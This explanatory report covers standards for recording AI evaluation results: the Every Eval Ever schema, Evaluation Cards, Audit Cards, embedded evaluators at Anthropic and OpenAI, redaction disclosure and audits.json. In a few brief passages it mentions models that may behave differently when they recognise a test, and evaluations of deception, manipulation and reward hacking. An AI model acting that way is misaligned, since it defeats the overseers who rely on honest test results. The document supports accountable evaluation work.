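Kunz and colleagues recommend defining criteria even for things nobody can yet measure automatically, and storing the manual evidence alongside the automated evidence. Otherwise, a dashboard built from the files would show five green checks for accuracy and bias and nothing for oversight, and readers could easily assume the oversight criteria had been met.

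They also warn that companies may work towards the metrics instead of the goal behind them. A bank could reduce its gender gap to 0.012 and stop looking for other kinds of unfairness. However, they note that human auditors may similarly concentrate on whatever is easiest to verify.

### A version for the public

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues admit that OSCAL's JSON files are for engineers and regulators, and that public accountability needs a separate, readable version. They suggest a viewer that turns findings and open items into an interactive risk register. This would help auditors, but a loan applicant is unlikely to use it.

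FedRAMP has a useful rule that cloud companies must generate their readable documents from the machine-readable data, which keeps the two versions consistent. Companies may still choose the presentation. Applying the rule to the credit trial as it stands could produce a line such as "Gender disparate impact: 0.818 (passed)". An applicant would learn very little from it, and the number may be wrong.

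A better sentence would be "In the data used to train this model, 65% of women and 72% of men had good credit". A program can write that only if the file contains both rates and identifies the favourable outcome. The team's software already reports rates for each group, so the file would need only the extra property for the favourable outcome.

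## A shared format for AI test results

In the OSCAL trial on credit data, a fairness ratio was hard to interpret because the file did not state which outcome was favourable. Benchmark scores depend on the test software, the settings and the scoring rule, but reports often leave these out too. In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a research community, launched Every Eval Ever, which combines a JSON schema for recording a score together with this context and a public database of results in the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the schema and a database of about 230,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

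An auditor who can reuse someone else's result doesn't have to pay to repeat the test. The team estimates that repeating every run in the database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on model prices, and considers the lower figure unrealistic.

### Why LLaMA 65B had two scores

Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard once noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. The benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the test software. The company ran three programs on the same questions: the code from the benchmark's creators, Stanford University's HELM, and lm-eval-harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. (A "harness" is software that runs a model on a benchmark and scores the answers.)

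| Software | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| HELM | The letter that the model writes, with anything else counted as wrong | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| lm-eval-harness | The most probable full answer, meaning the letter and its text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The prompts also differed slightly. For example, lm-eval-harness left out the line that names the subject. LLaMA beat Falcon under the first two programs and lost under the third, so the choice between the models could depend on the software.

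A record needs the software's version as well as its name. Contributors later changed lm-eval-harness to match the original code, so the name alone isn't enough to explain a score.

Software matters at least as much for AI agents, which work through a "scaffold", a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. Batzner and colleagues compare two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1%, compared with 42.2% with Claude Code.

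### Five blocks of information

Each record describes one run of one model. The first four blocks are in the main file, and the fifth is an optional companion file.

| Block | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source metadata | Who produced the result, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result comes from a document or directly from a test run |
| Model information | The model's identifier, and the online service or local software that ran it |
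| Generation configuration | Settings such as temperature (how random the answers are) and maximum output length |
| Evaluation results | The scores, what each one measures, its scale and direction, and any uncertainty |
| Instance-level data | Every question, answer and score, plus the tool calls for agents |

A separate field identifies the test software. This is a shortened, illustrative record of the lower LLaMA score:

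```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "documentation",
    "source_organization_name": "Hugging Face",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "lm-eval-harness", "version": "e47e01b"},
  "model_info": {"id": "meta/llama-65b"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "MMLU",
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_id": "accuracy",
      "lower_is_better": false,
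      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.488}
  }]
}
```

The record of the HELM result would have a different `eval_library`, so anyone who found both could see a likely reason for the gap.

Some fields are hard to fill in. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* lists 79 open comments on the schema from a review in July 2026. One unresolved problem is what `evaluator_relationship` should contain when a website republishes a score that the developer measured. A proposed fix would fill in the field based on who ran the test and record the website separately. The schema has no dedicated field for who paid for a test or how much access the evaluator had.

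### What a number means

A score of 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, and poor on a programming test that counts correct solutions. The schema therefore requires a direction for every metric, given in the record above as `"lower_is_better": false`. But a true-or-false field can't describe metrics such as the disparate impact ratios in the credit trial, which are best at 1 and worse the further they are above or below it.

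Perplexity has a clear direction but an ambiguous unit. It measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. For each piece of text, the software calculates a loss, which is larger when the model thought that piece was unlikely. It adds up the losses and divides by the length of the text:

perplexity = e^(summed loss / length)

Some programs measure length in words and others in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. Suppose the summed loss is 2,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens, or 800 words:

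- per token: e^(2,000 / 1,000) = e^2 ≈ 7.4
- per word: e^(2,000 / 800) = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2

The model and its predictions are the same in both lines. Developers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they compared 7.4 before compression with 12.2 afterwards, they would conclude that an undamaged model was severely damaged.

Batzner and colleagues give Llama-2-7B's perplexity as 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text, and OPT-6.7B's as 10.86 and 12.29. These figures imply that Llama splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT into about 1.05. Using more tokens for the same text spreads the total loss over more of them, which lowers the perplexity per token. So even correctly labelled per-token scores may not be comparable if the models split text differently.

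Every Eval Ever keeps the names that lm-eval-harness uses, such as `word_perplexity` and `byte_perplexity`, so a program won't average them together by accident. People contributed the per-token results by hand from other scripts. If a contributor had typed only "perplexity", the unit would have been unclear. Metric identifiers drew nine open comments in the July review, more than any other field.

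### Converting existing results

Few people would retype old results into a new format, so the team wrote converters for three widely used programs:

- Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps a whole run in one log. The converter extracts the scores and settings, and records which model graded the answers if a model did so. It attaches a standard error to the score it belongs to instead of treating it as another score.
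- HELM spreads a run over several files, which the converter has to combine. If the optional file of overall statistics is missing, the new record may contain no overall scores.
- lm-eval-harness records whether higher is better. The converter reverses that value to fill in `lower_is_better`.

When an individual answer has no numeric score, the converter for lm-eval-harness gives it 0.0 by default and marks it as wrong. Suppose a model answers 90 of 95 scored questions correctly and the software fails to score another five. The model's accuracy on the scored questions is 94.7%, but anyone who recalculates it from the converted answers will get 90%. Leaving the missing scores empty would be safer.

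Volunteers have added converters for public leaderboards, but a converter can't recover settings that a leaderboard never published.

Before a record enters the database, software checks it against the schema and warns about likely duplicates.

### Missing settings

The schema accepts partial records. If it required the temperature, for example, the database would have to exclude most existing results. The cost of this choice is that many valid records contain little context. This table shows how often contributors filled in some of the fields, averaged over the 31 source formats:

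| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or repository of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the online service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Model size | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

These averages give every format the same weight, however many results it supplied. If every result counts equally, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases. The two figures differ because a few large sources dominate the database. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers rarely name the platform.

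Contributors also record missing information in different ways. About 81% of runs list no platform, and another 18% list it as "unknown". A simple program would count "unknown" as an answer and score those records as more complete. The July review left open whether "unknown" is the right default for every kind of field, including numbers.

### Conflicts and corrections

Each record has a random identifier as its file name, which keeps two different runs separate even if nobody recorded the setting that differed between them. If the identifier were built from the model, benchmark and settings, those runs would look identical. However, random identifiers allow the same result to enter the database twice under different names. The validation software warns about duplicates but does not reject them, so researchers have to remove them before calculating an average.

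The database also keeps results that disagree, including both LLaMA scores, and the maintainers do not decide which valid run is "correct". If developers object that a leaderboard tested their agent with outdated software, the maintainers would keep the leaderboard's result, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run. This seems right for a public archive, since deleting the old score would hide what people had relied on.

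To correct a typing error, a contributor adds a new record. The old record stays in the database with a `superseded_by` field that points to the new one, which has a `preceded_by` field that points back. If a result turns out to be faulty, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a reason. People can therefore still repeat earlier analyses. The team called these rules a proposal because nobody had yet disputed a contribution.

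Adding `superseded_by` to an old file changes its hash, so an auditor who saved the original hash could mistake an honest correction for tampering. Keeping corrections in a separate list would avoid this.

### Rerunning three models

Batzner and colleagues tested whether they could reproduce HELM's published results. They reran three models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks, for a total of 42 comparisons. They converted the old and new results to Every Eval Ever and matched the questions using a hash of each prompt and its correct answer. Then they counted how often the two scores for a question were the same.

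Three of the 42 comparisons failed completely, all on Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. The two runs used the same 1,000 question numbers but had no questions in common. An update to pandas, a data-processing library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same random selection picked different products. Matching by question number would have compared answers to different questions without any warning.

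The largest disagreement among the other 39 was for Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. In the published results, its answers were empty and scored zero because HELM had set the model to stop at the first line break, and every answer began with one. In the rerun, the model produced text and got some answers right, so the published zeros did not measure its reasoning. The converted records showed the empty answers, but the team had to search HELM's own files to find the cause.

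On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores matched for each model. That is roughly what one would expect from a test with a high temperature, where answers vary from run to run. If a model has a 4% chance of getting each question right, two runs will agree on this share of questions:

0.04² + 0.96² = 0.923, or about 92%

When the two runs agree, they are usually both wrong. A high agreement rate therefore shows that a result is repeatable, not that the model is good.

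Some smaller differences, mostly for Pythia, remain unexplained. The team could find these problems only because it had the individual answers, which many sources do not publish.

### From records to Evaluation Cards

Every Eval Ever records are easy for programs to read but hard for most people. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The team based the site on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who work on AI evaluation or policy. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results.

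The software first has to work out which names refer to the same thing. One source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4". The software gives both the same standard identifier and keeps the original names so a person can check the match. The team checked a random sample of 200 names each for models, metrics and benchmarks. The software handled 98.3% of model names correctly, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. When it gets a benchmark wrong, the site may compare scores from different tests or miss that two organisations used the same one.

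The site also sorts scores into five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite that combines several, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark, and a metric. For example, one HELM record for GPT-4o contains scores on five benchmarks and their mean. The site separates all six, so readers can compare the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with other organisations' scores. It leaves the mean out of overall comparisons. Every Eval Ever has no field that marks a score as an average of others, and one contributor to the July review complained of having to guess which scores were averages.

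Four signals help readers judge the results:

| Signal | What it tells the reader | How the site determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether basic settings for repeating the test are available | Flags a result if the temperature or maximum output length is missing. Agent tests also need the harness, test plan and limits. |
| Completeness | How much documentation the benchmark has | Averages how fully 28 fields are filled in |
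| Provenance | Who reported the score | Shows whether it was the developer, an independent party or both together, whether anyone else reported it, and which risks relate to the benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether scores differ between test setups or between reporters | Flags a gap of more than 5% of the metric's scale |

Unlike the Eticas leaflet, the site gives no letter grades, and it has no pass mark.

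### One missing setting in two views

Suppose a record contains everything except the temperature. In the research view, the site flags a reproducibility gap and lists `temperature` as the missing field. In the default summary view, the same gap appears as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The summary is easier to read but wrong in this case. Temperature controls how random the answers are, and the prompt is the text the model receives. A regulator who read the summary might ask the developer for the prompt, receive it and still be unable to repeat the test. "Some settings needed to repeat this test are missing" would be just as easy to read and also true.

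If two scores differ, researchers see which settings changed, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt, while other readers see a general warning in the summary view. The summary view also shortens the description of a metric to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". The policy specialists in the interviews had asked for clear conclusions because they have little time for technical details. Their comments on the site were mostly positive, but the team has not yet systematically tested how well people use or understand it.

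### What the cards reveal about reporting

Ghosh and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an independent party had reported results. On average, developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields and independent parties 16.6%.

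The 96.5% partly reflects how the team defined the signal. The version of lm-eval-harness that gave LLaMA 48.8% compared the probabilities of ready-made answers and generated no text. Temperature and output length don't affect such a test, but the signal would still flag it for leaving them out. The signal also misses other gaps, because a result can pass even if the prompt or the model's exact version is missing.

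The coalition has since revised the signal. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, developers should now also disclose the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts, among other items. The coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* counts only the items that apply to each test, and finds at least one missing for 78% of 134,652 combinations. The drop from 96.5% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because the signal's definition and the collection of results have both changed.

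The median benchmark's documentation was 10.7% complete, or three of the 28 fields. This figure depends heavily on Auto-BenchmarkCards, which supplies many of the fields. The tool uses a language model to write structured descriptions from papers and websites. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median probably reflects a benchmark without one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. A benchmark with an excellent paper could therefore score very low until the tool has processed it.

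For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

Ghosh and colleagues give two figures for how often reporters disagree:

- Among the pairs with several reporters, about 900 in total, 7.2% had a gap above the 5% threshold on at least one metric.
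- Among 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had used the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had such a gap.

The most likely reason for the difference is that most of the 900 pairs share no metric, so they could not be compared. The 51.9% figure better shows what happens when two organisations appear to measure the same thing, but it comes from a small and probably unusual set of results.

Some of those gaps may also come from errors in matching model names. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

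### What the signals can't show

Completeness measures documentation, not rigour. A benchmark with wrong answers in its answer key could still have all 28 fields filled in. Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as proof of a good evaluation. The cards also leave out anything that nobody publishes, such as trial runs and decisions made before the test. In its guidance for policymakers, the EvalEval Coalition states that the cards only show how far someone could audit a claim and do not replace an audit.

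The threshold for comparability is statistically flawed because it is 5% for every test, whatever the sample size. Suppose a model gets 80% of a large pool of questions right, and two organisations each test it on 100 random questions from that pool. Their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, just by chance. With 10,000 questions each, a gap of four points would almost certainly be real, but the site wouldn't flag it. A better rule would take the number of questions into account, although records often lack that number too. The 5% threshold also needs a scale with a maximum, which perplexity doesn't have.

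### Sharing results with other software

Other projects have begun to connect to Every Eval Ever. Developers of the website software Drupal have proposed basing their own AI test results on its schema, with extra details in the fields the schema reserves for additions.

The EvalEval Coalition has also built a converter that sends scores to model pages on Hugging Face, as *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains. It supports four benchmarks so far. Hugging Face requires only the dataset, the task and the score, so a model page can show a result without its settings. The page links to the full record, which includes them.

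Before sending anything, the converter checks whether the model page already has a score for the same dataset and task. If the scores differ, it reports a conflict for the contributor to resolve, whereas Every Eval Ever would keep both results.

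## Audit reports on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The few companies that build them decide what outsiders may examine, so details of funding and access matter most for these models. Every Eval Ever has no dedicated fields for those details. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of the context an evaluation report should give, and measures how much of it 20 published reports contained.

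### Six features and three principles

The team chose the card's contents by reading 25 papers on evaluation and auditing, then refined them after interviewing ten experts.

| Feature | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Who | The auditors' expertise, track record and possible biases |
| What | The model or system, the type of test, and the conditions under which the findings go out of date |
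| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could examine, and how much time, money and computing power they had |
| Integrity | How someone chose the auditors, and who paid them |
| Review | Any independent review, ways to correct mistakes, a summary for lay readers and definitions |

Three principles apply to all six: the report should state its justification, its assumptions and its limitations. Suppose an auditor uses exam questions in virology to judge whether a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The justification is the argument for using exam questions. One assumption is that an amateur with the right answers could also do the laboratory work. One limitation is that nobody tried the laboratory work. Stating all three lets a reader accept the score but still reject the auditor's conclusion.

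A developer can release an audit card as a separate document or add the same details to the model card or system card it already publishes.

### Twenty reports, little about money or access

The 20 reports date from 2023 to early 2025. Judging by the names in the published table, 13 came from developers and seven from outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Staufer and colleagues scored each report on every feature and principle, giving 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none.

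The scores measured only the reporting, not the quality of the work. A team that said it had no review process and explained why would get the full score of 2 for review, while a careful evaluation with a terse report would score badly.

| Component | Average score | Reports scoring at least 1, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 | 18 |
| What (scope) | 1.25 | 20 |
| How | 1.15 | 20 |
| Justification | 1.10 | 18 |
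| Review | 1.10 | 18 |
| Who | 0.75 | 12 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 | 12 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 |
| Integrity | 0.15 | 3 |
| All components | 0.86 | |

No report scored 2 for access or integrity. Outside evaluators did slightly better overall, averaging about 0.97 compared with 0.80 for developers. But all seven of their reports scored 0 for integrity, even though independence is an outside evaluator's main advantage. Developers earned the only three points for integrity, mostly for describing contracts with the people who did the same tasks as the model for comparison, not contracts with the auditors.

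The score of 1.10 for review overstates how well the reports documented their review, because that feature also covers summaries and definitions. Only four reports stated whether they had gone through peer review or quality checks before publication. None gave the expiry conditions that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Scores also varied within one organisation. Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, and the second figure was the highest of all.

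Small differences between averages mean little, because the three-step scale is coarse and the team picked the reports for their focus on frontier systems. But the gap between scope and integrity is much too large to dismiss for those reasons. The newest report in the sample is from February 2025, so the figures describe a time before evaluators began working inside AI companies.

### Frameworks and interviews

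Staufer and colleagues also checked 21 governance frameworks, drawn from laws, official guidance, voluntary norms and company policies. Eight called for reports to disclose matters of integrity. Only two called for details of access and resources, namely the EU's AI Act together with a draft of its code of practice, and an international scientific report on AI safety. None of the six company policies covered access. Some of this is out of date, because the American entry was an executive order that the US government had already repealed and the Brazilian one was a bill.

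In the interviews, experts said they judged evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. Evaluations often had to fit a company's launch schedule, and several experts wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take. Policymakers mostly read the reports at a high level, so the main readers were other evaluators.

The objection that writing audit cards takes time from testing that small organisations can't spare seems overstated for most fields on the card, because an auditor already knows who is paying and how many weeks the work lasted. Getting the company's permission to publish those facts is probably harder than writing them down. A more serious problem, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, is that readers can't easily verify what a card discloses.

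### Evaluators move in

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which itself evaluates frontier models, therefore wants "embedded" evaluators who work inside the company with employee-level access.

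Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR examines the evidence instead and publishes its conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

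A month later came OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for two of the teams at OpenAI:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
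| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two reports | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
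| What readers can learn about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how that affected the conclusions |

OpenAI also has "responsible disclosure periods", under which it can ask an assessor to delay publication.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

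One term in the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes bars Apollo Research from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo Research can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

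### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they have confidence in the technology.

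Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. An honest audit card would mention both under integrity.

Social ties can create a conflict of interest even when no money is involved. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it.

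The social ties should be disclosed, but METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The point about revocable access is harder to answer, since an evaluator who expects to lose access may soften a report without being asked.

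Companies also choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both had publicly endorsed editorial independence weeks earlier. Ideas under discussion included having company staff observe the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect secrets but make it harder to compare the two companies.

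### A six-week pilot as an audit card

The fullest public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026. The work was due to start in early December, so a card can so far describe only the plan:

| Feature | Entry | Code or prose? |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Transluce, a non-profit research lab. OpenAI approves each member of the embedded team. | Code for the name and approval, prose for expertise |
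| What | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Mostly prose |
| How | Review the tests and past transcripts, and run some of Transluce's own tests | Prose |
| Access and resources | Six weeks, a handful of models including at least one internal-only model, and the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides on requests for more. | Mostly code |
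| Integrity | No payment. OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace, and screens staff for conflicts of interest. | Code, with prose for any conflict |
| Review | OpenAI sees the report first. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. | Code |

The main limitations are already clear. Access is narrower than an employee's, and there are no published results about internal-only models. Transluce will have to add the assumptions and justifications to its final report.

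The coded part could look like this:

```yaml
access:
  weeks: 6
  raw_reasoning: true
  internal_only_models: true
payment_from_developer: none
support_in_kind: [computing, devices, workspace]
publication:
  developer_sees_first: true
  developer_can_request_redactions: true
  internal_only_results: prohibited
```

A program could search a hundred such files to list every evaluation in which the developer approved the auditors' staff, or to compare how long auditors had access at different companies.

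A company survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows how much the choice of codes matters. It asked for the longest continuous access an evaluator had before a model's release, with "more than five weeks" as the top option. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo Research's four months would both fall under that option. Another option, that evaluators may publish independently after company review and possible redaction, also fits both teams but omits the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Storing the number of weeks would preserve the difference in access. The ban needs its own field, and someone has to know about the ban to add one.

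Some entries in an audit report will always need prose. For example, Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A program can count the refusals, but three trivial ones may matter less than one that kept the team from seeing the most worrying transcripts.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare their conditions without needing a new format.

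### Showing what someone removed

A redacted report can mislead readers who don't know that anything is missing. METR addresses this with a short redaction summary. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the summary states that the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

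In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR therefore added a table to the summary listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table was difficult to write because some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

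These statements should affect how much weight a reader gives the two reports, but they are less useful for finding out what each conclusion depends on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* goes further and tries to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced a conclusion. METR had read five passages that were missing from the public version of Anthropic's February risk report.

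Careful wording can also mislead readers when nothing is visibly missing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording would also have fit a speed-up of 1.3. Publishing a range, such as 1.8 to 2.2, would have kept the exact figure private while showing that the speed-up was close to 2.

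Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against secrecy. Auditing private evidence works best when everyone agrees on the method and on what the company is claiming. For the risk of losing control of AI, there are no settled methods, and companies don't make standardised claims. Outsiders who see only a verdict then have to trust the auditor's judgement, and the field can't learn from the evidence. Anthropic, however, said its redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers, which would be a safety concern as well as a commercial one. But a person who knew of earlier dealings with the labs told Reuters that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

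A file format can't settle what should be secret, but it can prevent silent removal. Each piece of evidence could have a status, as in this invented example:

```yaml
conclusion: Catastrophic risk is low
evidence:
  - {id: E1, status: public}
  - id: E2
    status: redacted
    requested_by: developer
    reason: could help competitors
    important_to_conclusion: true
  - {id: E3, status: refused}
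```

Here "redacted" means that the auditor saw the evidence but the reader can't, and "refused" means that the auditor never saw it. An empty field could mean either, or that nobody asked for the evidence. With these labels, a program could find every conclusion that depends on hidden evidence, though it would still rely on the auditor to judge honestly what was important.

During its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR asked the company to complete an assurance checklist about assumptions its assessment depended on, but METR could not publish the responses. A public file could at least list the checklist items and mark each answer as redacted.

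A hash could connect the public and private versions. Transluce's full report will go to the board committee, so the public version could include a hash of that full report. The committee could compute the hash of its own copy and confirm that the two match. (Luxembourg's assessment software for regulatory sandboxes instead controls who sees which evidence by their role.)

A plain hash can reveal a short secret, though. If the versions differ only in a speed-up figure between 1.00 and 3.00, a reader could insert each of the 201 possible two-decimal values into the public text, hash each result and find the match in under a second. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to the private version before hashing it, and keeping that string secret.

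### Finding the reports with audits.json

New York City's law on hiring tools requires employers to publish bias audits, but researchers have struggled to find them. *Automated Discovery Of Audit Reports (audits.json)*, a 2025 paper by Gillmor and Gerchick of the American Civil Liberties Union, therefore proposes a standard location on every organisation's website. For a company at example.com, the address would be `https://example.com/.well-known/audits.json`.

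The file has two parts. One lists the audits, each with a title, a publication date and links. The other connects parts of the business, such as job adverts, to the relevant regulations and audits. Here is an invented file for an AI developer:

```json
{
  "operations": [{
    "urls": ["https://lab.example/models/model-7"],
    "regs": ["https://law.example/ai-audit-act"],
    "audits": ["alignment-2026"]
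  }],
  "audits": {
    "alignment-2026": {
      "title": "Independent review of alignment tests",
      "date": "2026-11-30",
      "urls": [
        "https://evaluator.example/report.pdf",
        "https://evaluator.example/audit-card.json"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

A program could start from this file and collect both the report for people and the audit card for machines. Gillmor and Gerchick chose not to specify what the reports should contain, because laws differ in what they require. As a result, a program can't tell from the file which link leads to which version, who carried out the audit or whether the system passed.

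The draft includes a schema, but the schema can't check that an audit named in the first part exists in the second. A typo such as "aligment-2026" would pass validation, so software has to check for it separately.

A bigger obstacle for frontier models is that the schema requires at least one link under `regs`, which is meant for regulatory guidance, but the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. A developer would have to link to something else, such as its own safety policy, or leave the audit out. Making the field optional would fix this.

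The proposal is also only an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts expire after six months unless a newer version replaces them, and the December 2025 version expired on 7 June 2026. A city could still write the idea into law, and the draft includes sample wording for this. Without such a law, the audited company decides what goes into its file and can leave out an unfavourable report.

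## Luxembourg's assessment software for regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests its AI system under the supervision of a public authority. Every EU country will soon have to offer one. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, October 2026) describes open-source software for the technical side of this work. The team comes from the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) and the University of Luxembourg. Like the Dutch government's reporting standard, the Configurator is designed to keep test results and checklist answers together. It can also run the tests, control who sees the results and produce a report.

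### Sandboxes under the AI Act

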